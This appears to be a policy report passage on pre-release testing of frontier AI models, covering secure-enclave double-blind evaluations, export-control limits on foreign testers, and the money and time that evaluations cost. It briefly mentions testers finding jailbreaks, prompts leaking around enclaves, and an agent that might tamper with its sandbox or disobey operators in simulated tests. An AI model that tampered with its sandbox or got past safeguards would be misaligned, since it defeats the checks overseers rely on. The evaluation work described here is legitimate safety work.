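4. **Both sides approve the computation.** They review the code that will put the questions to the model. If a piece of code is itself a trade secret, its owner can black it out, provided that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Dummy versions of the model and questions let the programmers test their code beforehand.

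5. **Only the agreed results leave.** The enclave runs the approved code and sends the results to whichever side the two have chosen. It then deletes everything and shuts down.

The approval step matters as much as the encryption, because an enclave will protect any program that both sides have approved, even one that copies the questions to the developer.

### The first trial: GPT-2 and five biology questions

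In 2024 UK AISI and Anthropic tried the procedure with OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes PySyft, the software that handles the uploads and approvals. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the result. The trial used public stand-ins for both sides' secrets. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, replaced one of Anthropic's models, and five rows from CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions, replaced the institute's confidential data.

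UK AISI and Anthropic each ran a small cluster of ordinary computers that held its own material. The enclave was on Microsoft's Azure cloud, on a machine with AMD memory protection and an NVIDIA H100, a chip for running AI models. A researcher could look at dummy versions of the model and data, then write and submit test code. After staff on both sides reviewed and signed the code, the researcher ran it and received the output.

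OpenMined and its partners timed their whole trial at 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4 percent of the total. People spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of under two hours for running the evaluation.

Five questions were too few to measure a model's knowledge of biology, but the organisers wanted to test the procedure. They showed that a government institute and an AI company could agree on a computation and run it without exchanging files. The protection was incomplete because the researcher could see the model's full architecture. That was harmless with GPT-2, but a frontier developer would object.

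### The second trial: a Google model and unseen questions

The next trial protected real secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, evaluated Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. Google DeepMind announced the trial in August 2026 in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, and *Double Blind Evals* gives the technical details.

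The questions came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed them. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, as well as cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff encrypted the questions, then decrypted and graded the model's answers.

The enclave ran on Google's own cloud, on a machine with a single NVIDIA H100 and memory protection from Intel. Trask and colleagues say the enclave reduces computing speed by less than 5 percent, but they took that figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article rather than measuring it in the trial. They do not report the number of questions or the model's scores, so their paper can't be used to judge how safe the model is, but it is evidence that the method can run on a commercial model.

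A separate run on the same model is more relevant to the choice between domestic and foreign evaluators, because a national institute tested a foreign company's private model. Singapore's AI safety institute used private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the institute could not see the weights, and Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

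This protection was incomplete. Some of the code that ran the model was Google's own, and rewriting it with public components would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted that it could not inspect all of this code or confine it to the approved list of functions. Outsiders also could not rebuild some of the enclave's system software to check its fingerprints, and Google's services both signed and verified the attestation report.

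Google thus owned the model, the cloud and part of the checking process. The weights were very safe from AVERI, since they never left Google's machines. AVERI's questions were safer than over an ordinary connection, but AVERI still had to place considerable trust in Google. The 2024 trial was better in this respect because Microsoft owned the cloud.

The choice of model also limits what the trial can show. The paper on the trial describes Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as "frontier-class", but it is one of Google's small, cheap models and had been on sale since 2025. Nobody has publicly reported using mutual secrecy for a pre-release evaluation of a leading model.

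### Trusting the chip maker and the cloud

An enclave replaces trust in the other side with trust in the companies that make the chips and run the cloud. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that cheating is still possible, but the system is meant to ensure that it would require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude. Neither side can inspect the lowest layers of software in the chips, so both must rely on the manufacturer's assurances about them. This software is the same for every customer, though, which makes it poorly suited to targeting a particular evaluator.

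Microsoft, Google, NVIDIA, AMD and Intel supplied the clouds and main chips for the two trials. All five are American, so for most countries they are foreign companies. An American developer can be fairly relaxed about sharing an enclave with British officials, but those officials are relying on companies that the US government could, in principle, order to cooperate with each other. Either party can host an enclave, so Britain could keep the machine in a British data centre, but it would still need American chips.

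A Korean developer that invites UK AISI to test its model in an American enclave involves a third country. Korean officials might reasonably prefer to keep the model on Korean servers and let the British testers connect to it.

Enclaves can also fail without collusion. Attackers have extracted protected data from earlier secure hardware by measuring side effects such as timing, or by deliberately causing faults. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, reports that OpenRouter cut off three providers after Moore's decoy campaign. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only on protected hardware. The hardware itself may not have failed, because a prompt can also leak before it reaches the enclave or through faulty software inside it. An evaluator therefore has to examine the prompt's whole path, since a valid certificate from the chip covers only part of it.

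### Large models, agents and human testers

Both trials used models that fit on one H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so its weights alone would need at least 13 of these chips. Trask and colleagues say that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters. The protection would then have to cover many machines and all the traffic between them. The organisers of the 2024 trial warned that the timing of this traffic could reveal how a model works.

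This looks like an engineering problem that developers have their own reasons to solve. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, in which a customer's prompt stays encrypted until it reaches a protected machine. If OpenAI can serve its largest models to customers this way, it could probably serve them to a national institute too.

Agents are harder to test this way. Both trials put questions to a model and collected the answers, but an agent in a cyber test needs tools and a network of target computers, and may work for hours. An evaluator could put the targets inside the enclave, but the developer would then have to approve or restrict far more code. Giving the agent internet access would open the channel that the enclave is supposed to close. Isaac and colleagues expect mutual secrecy to be particularly valuable for cybersecurity tests. That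 may be true for written questions about hacking, but the trials don't show that it works for a simulated attack.

Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could also help contain an agent, because if a model tampered with its sandbox, the fingerprints would no longer match and the machine would halt. But the procedure they describe takes the fingerprints as the software loads, so catching an agent that tampers with it later would require repeated checks while the software runs.

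Human testers trying to break a model's safeguards read each answer before adapting their next prompt. An encrypted connection can support this, but the answers must leave the enclave, so the evaluator ends up holding dangerous text and working attacks. The developer also cannot see whether someone testing a model without safeguards is doing the agreed work or getting help with a real crime. It could ask for an automatic filter inside the enclave, but the filter might miss misuse or block legitimate tests.

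Needing approval for each new step would also slow down exploratory work. In the 2024 trial, everything except the computing took almost 27 minutes. At that rate, a team running 200 separately approved experiments would spend about 90 hours on steps other than computing. In practice, the two sides would have to agree in advance on a range of permitted experiments, which gives the evaluator more freedom but leaves the developer less certain about what the evaluator is doing.

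### Where the evaluator's nationality stops mattering

Secrecy is no longer a good reason to prefer a domestic evaluator for tests that put a fixed set of questions to a model, including many tests of biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. The developer can keep its weights on its own servers, and an enclave can hide the questions if both governments trust the hardware. These safeguards come close to removing the added risk of using a foreign evaluator, at least for models small enough to run the way Google's did.

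An evaluator's nationality also matters little when it tries to break a model's safeguards from the outside. This kind of testing doesn't need an enclave. The weights stay with the developer, which has to learn about successful attacks whoever finds them. The developer and a foreign institute should still agree on how soon the institute will report those attacks and when it will delete its records of them.

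The premise still partly holds for long agent tests, because the transcripts are valuable to rivals and no trial has shown how to keep them from an evaluator that needs to study them. Testing at the developer's site would help if the evaluator's staff can do all their analysis there.

The confidentiality concern is strongest for white-box tests. In principle, an enclave could run an approved inspection of a model's internals and release only the findings, but the 2024 trial exposed the model's architecture and the Google trial did not include this kind of inspection. Until someone demonstrates it on a large model, a developer that fears foreign governments has a sound reason to offer deep access only at home or on its own premises.

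When test questions are classified, the evaluator's government takes the risk rather than the developer. The US government can test an American model on American hardware without trusting a foreign supplier, but Britain would have to trust one to run the same test. British officials may therefore keep their most sensitive questions for models whose weights they can run themselves.

No safeguard can keep the result from the evaluator. The two sides could agree that the enclave will release only a yes or no, such as whether the model exceeded a danger threshold, but a foreign government would still learn from a yes that the capability exists. Better encryption will not satisfy officials who want their own agencies to learn of the capability first.

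## When a government controls who may test its companies' models

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Three months earlier the US government had used export law to bar every foreigner from two Anthropic models. Neither measure followed a known leak from a foreign evaluator. These cases show that a developer's home government can block a foreign institute's access to models, however well the institute keeps secrets.

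### The request to hold models back from British testers

On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, the industry group it had formed around the original Mythos model. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before launch, although comparable American organisations had received access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper called this the first time the institute had missed a major model in this way.

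Anthropic did not explain the decision. It said in its announcement that it was working with the US government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible".

The British government avoided a public quarrel. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release "only last week", according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. But the Financial Times reported that UK officials were worried about a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies.

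On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported the White House request and said it came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first. Stan also quotes the official as saying that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Both companies declined to comment.

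The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without displeasing the White House. Reuters relayed the report in a story published by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), but had no immediate response from Trump's representatives or either company. In November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.

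British testers had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least its launch, 40 days before the reported reversal. The 17-day figure is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, so it measures the publicity better than the loss of access.

### What the institute missed

The clearest loss is the pre-release test of Mythos 5.1. UK AISI had tested Mythos Preview in April and found that it was the first model to finish a 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The same test on Mythos 5.1 would have shown whether the newer model succeeded more often.

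British testers could not wait until launch to test Mythos 5.1 either, because it never went on general sale. Developers are more likely to restrict the release of models they consider more dangerous, which makes foreign institutes more dependent on permission to test them.

The institute may also have missed Opus 5.5, Sol and Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked these models to the White House request, but neither company confirmed withholding them.

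Reuters gave no reason for the reversal and did not report whether UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1. It is also unclear whether American agencies still expect to test first, with the British following before launch, or whether both may now start together. There is no public account of what the American review found or whether anyone fixed a system because of it.

The official's claim of a consistent policy is hard to reconcile with earlier practice, unless the official meant only that American agencies start first. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), UK AISI and the US government had also both worked on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before that model's launch, so American review evidently did not require the British to wait until after launch.

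### The June ban on foreign nationals

The September request had no announced legal force, but Anthropic had recently seen what could follow a disagreement with Washington. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent it a letter barring foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

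The dispute was about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive had passed an Amazon researcher's findings to the administration. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow, that the minor flaws it revealed were already known, and that other public models could also find them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

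The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this letter as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

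Its legal basis was odd. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions in the letter:

- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela
- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of a 2018 law, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security

The first is a poor match for a ban that also covered the British, and the letter did not say what military-intelligence use the models would serve. The second is broader, but it applies only if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it.

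The government ended the ban in two steps. On 26 June it allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for and address security problems, tell the government about malicious activity, and help with standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the measure and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

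The ban's terms covered evaluators, though it was not aimed at them. A British official who had helped to test Fable 5 before launch would have needed a licence to use it again. This would have been true even in UK AISI's San Francisco office, unless the official was also an American citizen or permanent resident, and even then the institute itself was a foreign body.

### When a test counts as an export

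If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, American law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A developer that shows a controlled model's weights to a British tester in California may therefore be exporting them to Britain, even if the tester leaves with nothing. Inviting foreign testers to the developer's premises reduces the risk of theft but doesn't avoid this rule.

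Model weights are the technology itself, and both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review regard controlling them as the most natural use of export law. The government must first make a model subject to export controls, however. A Biden-era rule would have done this for the weights of some advanced models, but the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. Published weights generally fall outside these controls, so a foreign institute can download and test an open-weight model without a licence.

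Export controls are much less certain to cover remote access. Someone who sends prompts to a model never sees its weights, architecture or source code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access alone does not reveal a technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover them.

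The department could answer that distillation lets a user extract a model's abilities through its outputs. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because the rules already exempt a similar case. Releasing compiled software does not count as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some outputs are themselves controlled technology. The rules cover information necessary to develop certain restricted items, including equipment and software for cyberattacks. This matters more for evaluators than for ordinary customers, because a tester who uses a model without safeguards is trying to get answers that might qualify, such as working attack code. The developer could then need a licence for the transcript even if it needed none for the connection.

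The department never conceded that remote access was outside its power. In its letters of 26 and 30 June, it said that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, including for deemed exports, which left open the claim that Anthropic had needed one before. A company had already challenged that claim in a lawsuit filed on 23 June. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls the result a regulatory gray zone.

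South Korea and China control technology mainly through lists. Under South Korea's industrial technology protection law, the government keeps a list of "national core technologies". A company needs approval to sell or transfer one abroad if it developed the technology with state research money. Otherwise, it must notify the government, which can stop the export. If the list covered a Korean developer's model, state funding could make it harder for the developer to give that model to a foreign institute.

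China's technology export rules require a licence to export any technology on a restricted list. In 2020 the government added some AI technology for understanding speech and text, which might cover parts of a chatbot. The rules can also treat technical services as exports. A separate export control law covers items with military uses, and can apply when a Chinese company provides them to a foreigner inside China. Chinese developers have nevertheless published the weights of many advanced models, so these laws have not prevented foreigners from testing those models.

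None of the three systems has a settled rule for AI evaluation, but they seem to apply roughly as follows:

| Country | Giving a foreign tester the weights | Letting a foreign tester send prompts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | An export if the government controls the model | Disputed, though the June letter treated it as an export |
| South Korea | An export if the model contains a listed technology | Probably not an export if the tester receives only answers |
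| China | An export if the model contains a listed or otherwise controlled technology | Unclear, because an export can take the form of a service |

Keeping the model on the developer's own servers is therefore safer legally as well as technically. The law is least clear on white-box tests, which are also the hardest to do without exposing secrets.

### The American scheme for early access

In September, the White House wanted a testing sequence similar to the one in the executive order of 2 June. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* notes that the government's 30 days under that order come before other partners get access, not just before public release. If UK AISI counts as a partner, it has to wait until those 30 days are over.

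A draft in May allowed a longer period of up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the signed order gives officials no veto over a launch and leaves the release date to the developer.

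On 4 August the White House presented the detailed framework to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that those present agreed to it. CAISI's earlier testing agreements with five developers are separate, and attending the August meeting does not show that a company has submitted a model under the new framework.

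The order is public but the framework is not, so details of the framework come mostly from unnamed sources. They told reporters that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a "national security risk", without clearly defining either term. Under the framework, companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. Officials from several agencies would test it in a high-security environment that logs access, and the developer's employees might face limits on using the model in the meantime.

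The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. This spares their developers a delay, but some smaller companies fear that customers will prefer closed models with what looks like government approval. The omission is also strange from a safety point of view, because a developer can withdraw or repair a closed model after launch, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models. A foreign institute may be able to get early access to them more easily, since the 30-day wait would not apply.

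Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner" with early access. Seven weeks later, British officials could not look up the answer, which by then mattered a great deal to Britain.

It is also unclear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) noted that the government asked OpenAI in June to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. In July, CNBC's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of organisations allowed to use their restricted cyber models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). However, a company that has seen the Commerce Department shut down a rival's best product has a strong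 reason to participate.

### Should the home country test first?

Suppose a new model finds a security flaw in software that runs American power stations. Anyone who tests the model might find it too. The US government would want the power companies to fix the flaw before more people learn of it, and can organise the fix more easily than a foreign government can. Security researchers already follow this principle when they report a flaw privately and give the software's maker time to fix it before they publish.

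This is a good reason to briefly delay sharing dangerous findings, but it supports delaying tests only if the foreign testers would add noticeably to the danger. In September they probably would not have added much. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations, whose employees could use it to look for weaknesses while UK AISI could not. If the White House feared that too many people would learn what the model could find, it was odd to exclude a small team of British officials.

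Britain also runs much of the same software, so a flaw in a common operating system threatens a hospital in Leeds as much as one in Ohio. Once the maker issues a repair, both can install it, which means an American review can protect Britain too. But American testers are unlikely to spend their 30 days on systems that only British organisations use, and they may also miss things. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, said after the Mythos 5.1 decision that UK AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, making UK AISI wait delays testing by the institute with more capacity to do it.

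The 30-day delay can leave allies little or no time to test a model before release, because the US government asks for models that are almost ready to launch. Suppose a developer has such a version 40 days before release and the US government takes its full 30 days. UK AISI then has 10 days, which by its own 2024 timings is enough for the automated tests and perhaps nothing else. If the developer has that version only 30 days before release, UK AISI can't test it before launch unless the developer postpones.

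The reason officials gave, protecting domestic systems, also applies to only some tests. A model's skill at finding software flaws might expose American systems, which would need to be repaired first. Most tests for loss of control, such as whether a model disobeys its operators in a simulation, don't expose systems that need repair. The reason also makes little sense for safeguard tests, since the developer needs to hear about a broken filter early. A rule that puts domestic testing first to protect domestic systems should therefore cover only cyber tests.

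Some defenders of American control have a different concern. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. This argument would justify keeping the British out permanently, whereas the official's stated reason justifies only making them wait. It also overstates UK AISI's power, since the institute can't block a release and has been finding flaws that American companies then fix.

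The episode may leave allies with lasting uncertainty about their access to models. UK AISI needs staff and computing power in place before it knows whether a developer will let it test the next model. McBride considers any British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded from the episode that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

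A legal duty would help less than he suggests if the developer's own government objects. The company would then have to break one country's rules or stay out of the other's market. Europe has more legal power than Britain, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of talks to get Mythos 5 and still lacked Mythos 5.1 when it began testing in September. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, so this case did not test the Act's powers, but it does suggest that a large market is not enough to get an agency the newest model.

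Testing in parallel would address most of the American concern with less harm to allies. American and British testers could start on the same day, and the British could agree to report any serious flaw only to the US government and the model's developer until a fix was ready. The two governments came close to this with Fable 5, when both worked on its safeguards before launch.

Trust is difficult because British intelligence might want to keep a newly found flaw secret and use it for spying. American intelligence might want to do the same, so Britain has an equally good reason not to let the United States test the models first. Both governments would have to promise to get the flaws fixed, but neither could be certain that the other had reported everything it found.

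Parallel testing also requires an institute that American developers and officials consider worth including. South Korea had no channel for examining any model before release when Money Today published *Can't verify safety before launch?* in August. It would find it much harder than Britain to ask for a place.

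## What outside testing costs in money and time

Every government that tests a model before release adds to the bill, even if they all test at once. Somebody has to pay for the computing, the testers and the tests themselves, and the developer has to support each evaluator while a finished product may be waiting. The costs usually fall like this:

| Cost | What the evaluator pays | What the developer pays |
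|---|---|---|
| Computing | Its own servers and test software | The model's running costs, if it gives the evaluator free use |
| Expert hours | Its testers' salaries | Staff who set up access and answer questions |
| Test construction | Nearly all of it | Little |
| Security and legal work | Secure systems, staff vetting and its own lawyers | Access controls, its own lawyers and a review of the report |
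| Delay to release | Nothing directly | Lost or postponed sales |

METR, an American nonprofit, accepts no payment for evaluating frontier models, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens. Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades developers on safety. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary route to complying with the AI Act, agree to give evaluators adequate computing budgets and engineering support. British taxpayers pay the testers when UK AISI evaluates an American model.

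### Computing

The computing bill for an automated test is a simple product:

cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, describe a set of UK AISI capture-the-flag challenges with 71 tasks. Each model gets five attempts at each task and can use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For the price, Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, reports that the institute's best run with Claude Opus 4.6 used 100 million tokens and cost about $80, or $0.80 per million. If every attempt uses its full allowance, the sum is:

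71 × 5 × 50 million tokens × $0.80 per million tokens = $14,200

Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token, which raises the figure to $71,000. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute also gave the model ten attempts at its simulated network attack, with up to 100 million tokens each. Those attempts add at most $4,000, for a total of about $75,000.

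The actual cost was probably lower, because many attempts end early. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the average run with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At $10 each, 355 runs would cost $3,550.

Evaluators could save money by lowering the token limit, but they would miss some of what a model can do. About 8 percent of the tasks in that study were solved only after the institute raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million. For Mythos Preview, a limit of 10 million would cut the maximum bill for the 71 tasks from $71,000 to $14,200, but the institute might then report that the model can't do something it can.

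Longer tasks will cost much more. The Decoder reports that the institute found an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a human expert an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. At one billion tokens per attempt, the same 71 tasks would cost up to $1.42 million at Mythos Preview's price.

Evaluators can save some of this time and money by stopping a test once the answer is clear. *Optimal stopping* describes a UK AISI tool that does this. The tool cut 57 to 97 percent of planned runs in trials on public benchmarks, such as mathematics problems and writing tasks. The savings may be smaller for dangerous abilities, where one rare success can matter more than the average and the tool is designed to require more data.

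Prices outside cybersecurity are similar. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts one full run of PaperBench, in which an agent tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, at about $9,500. Testing nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000. Running each test eight times to measure the agents' reliability would cost about $320,000. Spending more doesn't always produce better results. On one web-browsing test, an agent that cost $1,577 to run succeeded 40 percent of the time, while another succeeded 42 percent of the time for $171.

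### Testers and test materials

Nobody seems to publish what expert time costs in a government evaluation, but a rough calculation suggests it often costs more than the computing. Ten specialists working eight-hour days for 20 business days put in 1,600 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, including overheads, that comes to $240,000, about three times the maximum computing bill for the Mythos Preview cyber tests.

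UK AISI needed only six hours of expert effort to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Safeguard testing isn't always that quick, because testers who find nothing have to keep going.

Building a test can cost more than running it because evaluators often need to know how well people do on the same tasks. For RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research problems, METR collected 71 attempts of up to eight hours each by human experts, or up to 568 hours of skilled work.

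The hardest cyber tests need unpublished software flaws, since a model may have read about published ones in training. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a client had asked for such a test. He said that a single serious flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model on it. One frontier developer dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could simply search the open internet for new flaws.

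These flaws also lose their value for testing once the software's maker learns of and fixes them. An evaluator that keeps them secret to protect its investment leaves everyone who uses the software exposed to attack. A national institute might get such flaws from its country's intelligence services, if it can keep them off a foreign developer's servers.

### Security, lawyers and lost sales

When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final model, access to its raw reasoning and a version without the usual restrictions. It also supplied a guide to setting up its coding software and updated answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account. None of this work was due to foreign testing, since both organisations are American.

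Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that a developer may have too few people who know how to give outsiders secure access. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using common standards to shorten negotiations. Brundage and colleagues note that developers now typically write a separate contract for each arrangement. Evaluators' security costs also continue between tests. The AI Security Institute still had security work to do in October 2026, after the overhaul that followed its cyber incident.

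Delay can cost more than everything else combined. If a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, holding it back for 30 days would cost $150 million, or 2,000 times the $75,000 computing bill. The daily figure is invented, and some customers would buy later, but the comparison helps explain why a developer might give evaluators plenty of free tokens but very little time.

### How long evaluators get

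miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, used Claude to collect published access times and then spot-checked them. The table gives the entries for 2025 and early 2026, plus METR's test of Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for access or testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
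| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" in METR's account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
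| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Developers don't publish a figure for every test, so the available figures may not be typical. In 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI reported longer testing periods to the Future of Life Institute, without naming their evaluators. Google DeepMind had given one evaluator three to five weeks with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and xAI had given one evaluator more than five weeks with Grok 4.

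Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Every testing period in the table is shorter, although METR first received a version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release. Charnock and colleagues believe evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The evaluation group Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

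Some evaluators complained to Axios that they now get days instead of weeks for testing, and that they often share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. The limit matters because the 71 cyber tasks can use up to 17.75 billion tokens. At that maximum, finishing them in three days of nonstop testing would take about 4.1 million tokens a minute. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed the voluntary system, in which evaluators have to stay on good terms with the companies whose models they test.

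Testers can also run out of time after a successful test. OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards in response to UK AISI's jailbreak, but the institute could not properly check the final version. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. That is some reassurance, but the institute was the obvious one to check the repair because it had found the weakness. If the jailbreak took six hours to find, a retest need not have taken weeks.

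OpenAI says it wants a diverse group of qualified assessors who can test its models regularly, and that it supports them in publishing detailed work after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Anthropic acknowledged giving evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 "fairly short notice". It gave METR longer with Mythos 5.1, but UK AISI reportedly got no time with that model before launch.

METR saved time on Mythos 5.1 by running only a few tests of its own and relying mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An evaluator that works this way can consider far more evidence than it could produce in ten days, but it has to trust the developer's numbers.

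Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, would rather have outsiders test models during training, since a misaligned model could do harm before its release. Earlier testing would also reduce the time pressure before launch. The evaluator would still need to run a short test at the end, because the model and its safeguards may change after the earlier tests.

### Three countries, 30 days each

Suppose three countries each want to test a finished model for 30 days, the maximum in the American scheme. They can test one after another, test at the same time, or let one institute test for all three.

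| Arrangement | Days until all three governments have a result | Total days of institute work |
|---|---|---|
| One after another | 90 | 90 |
| At the same time | 30 | 90 |
| One test accepted by all | 30 | 30 |

Anthropic had at least six major launches between 5 February and 22 September 2026: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Fable 5 with Mythos 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, and Opus 5.5. They were 46 days apart on average, and the last two were 21 days apart. If the three countries tested one after another, the developer would typically have about two newer models ready when the third finished.

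The developer could still launch a model every 46 days, because the first institute could start on the next model while the second tested the current one. But every launch would come 90 days late, and a competitor whose government required only one test would have a 60-day advantage. If each country took eight days, as UK AISI did with Opus 4.5, that would cut the delay to 24 days.

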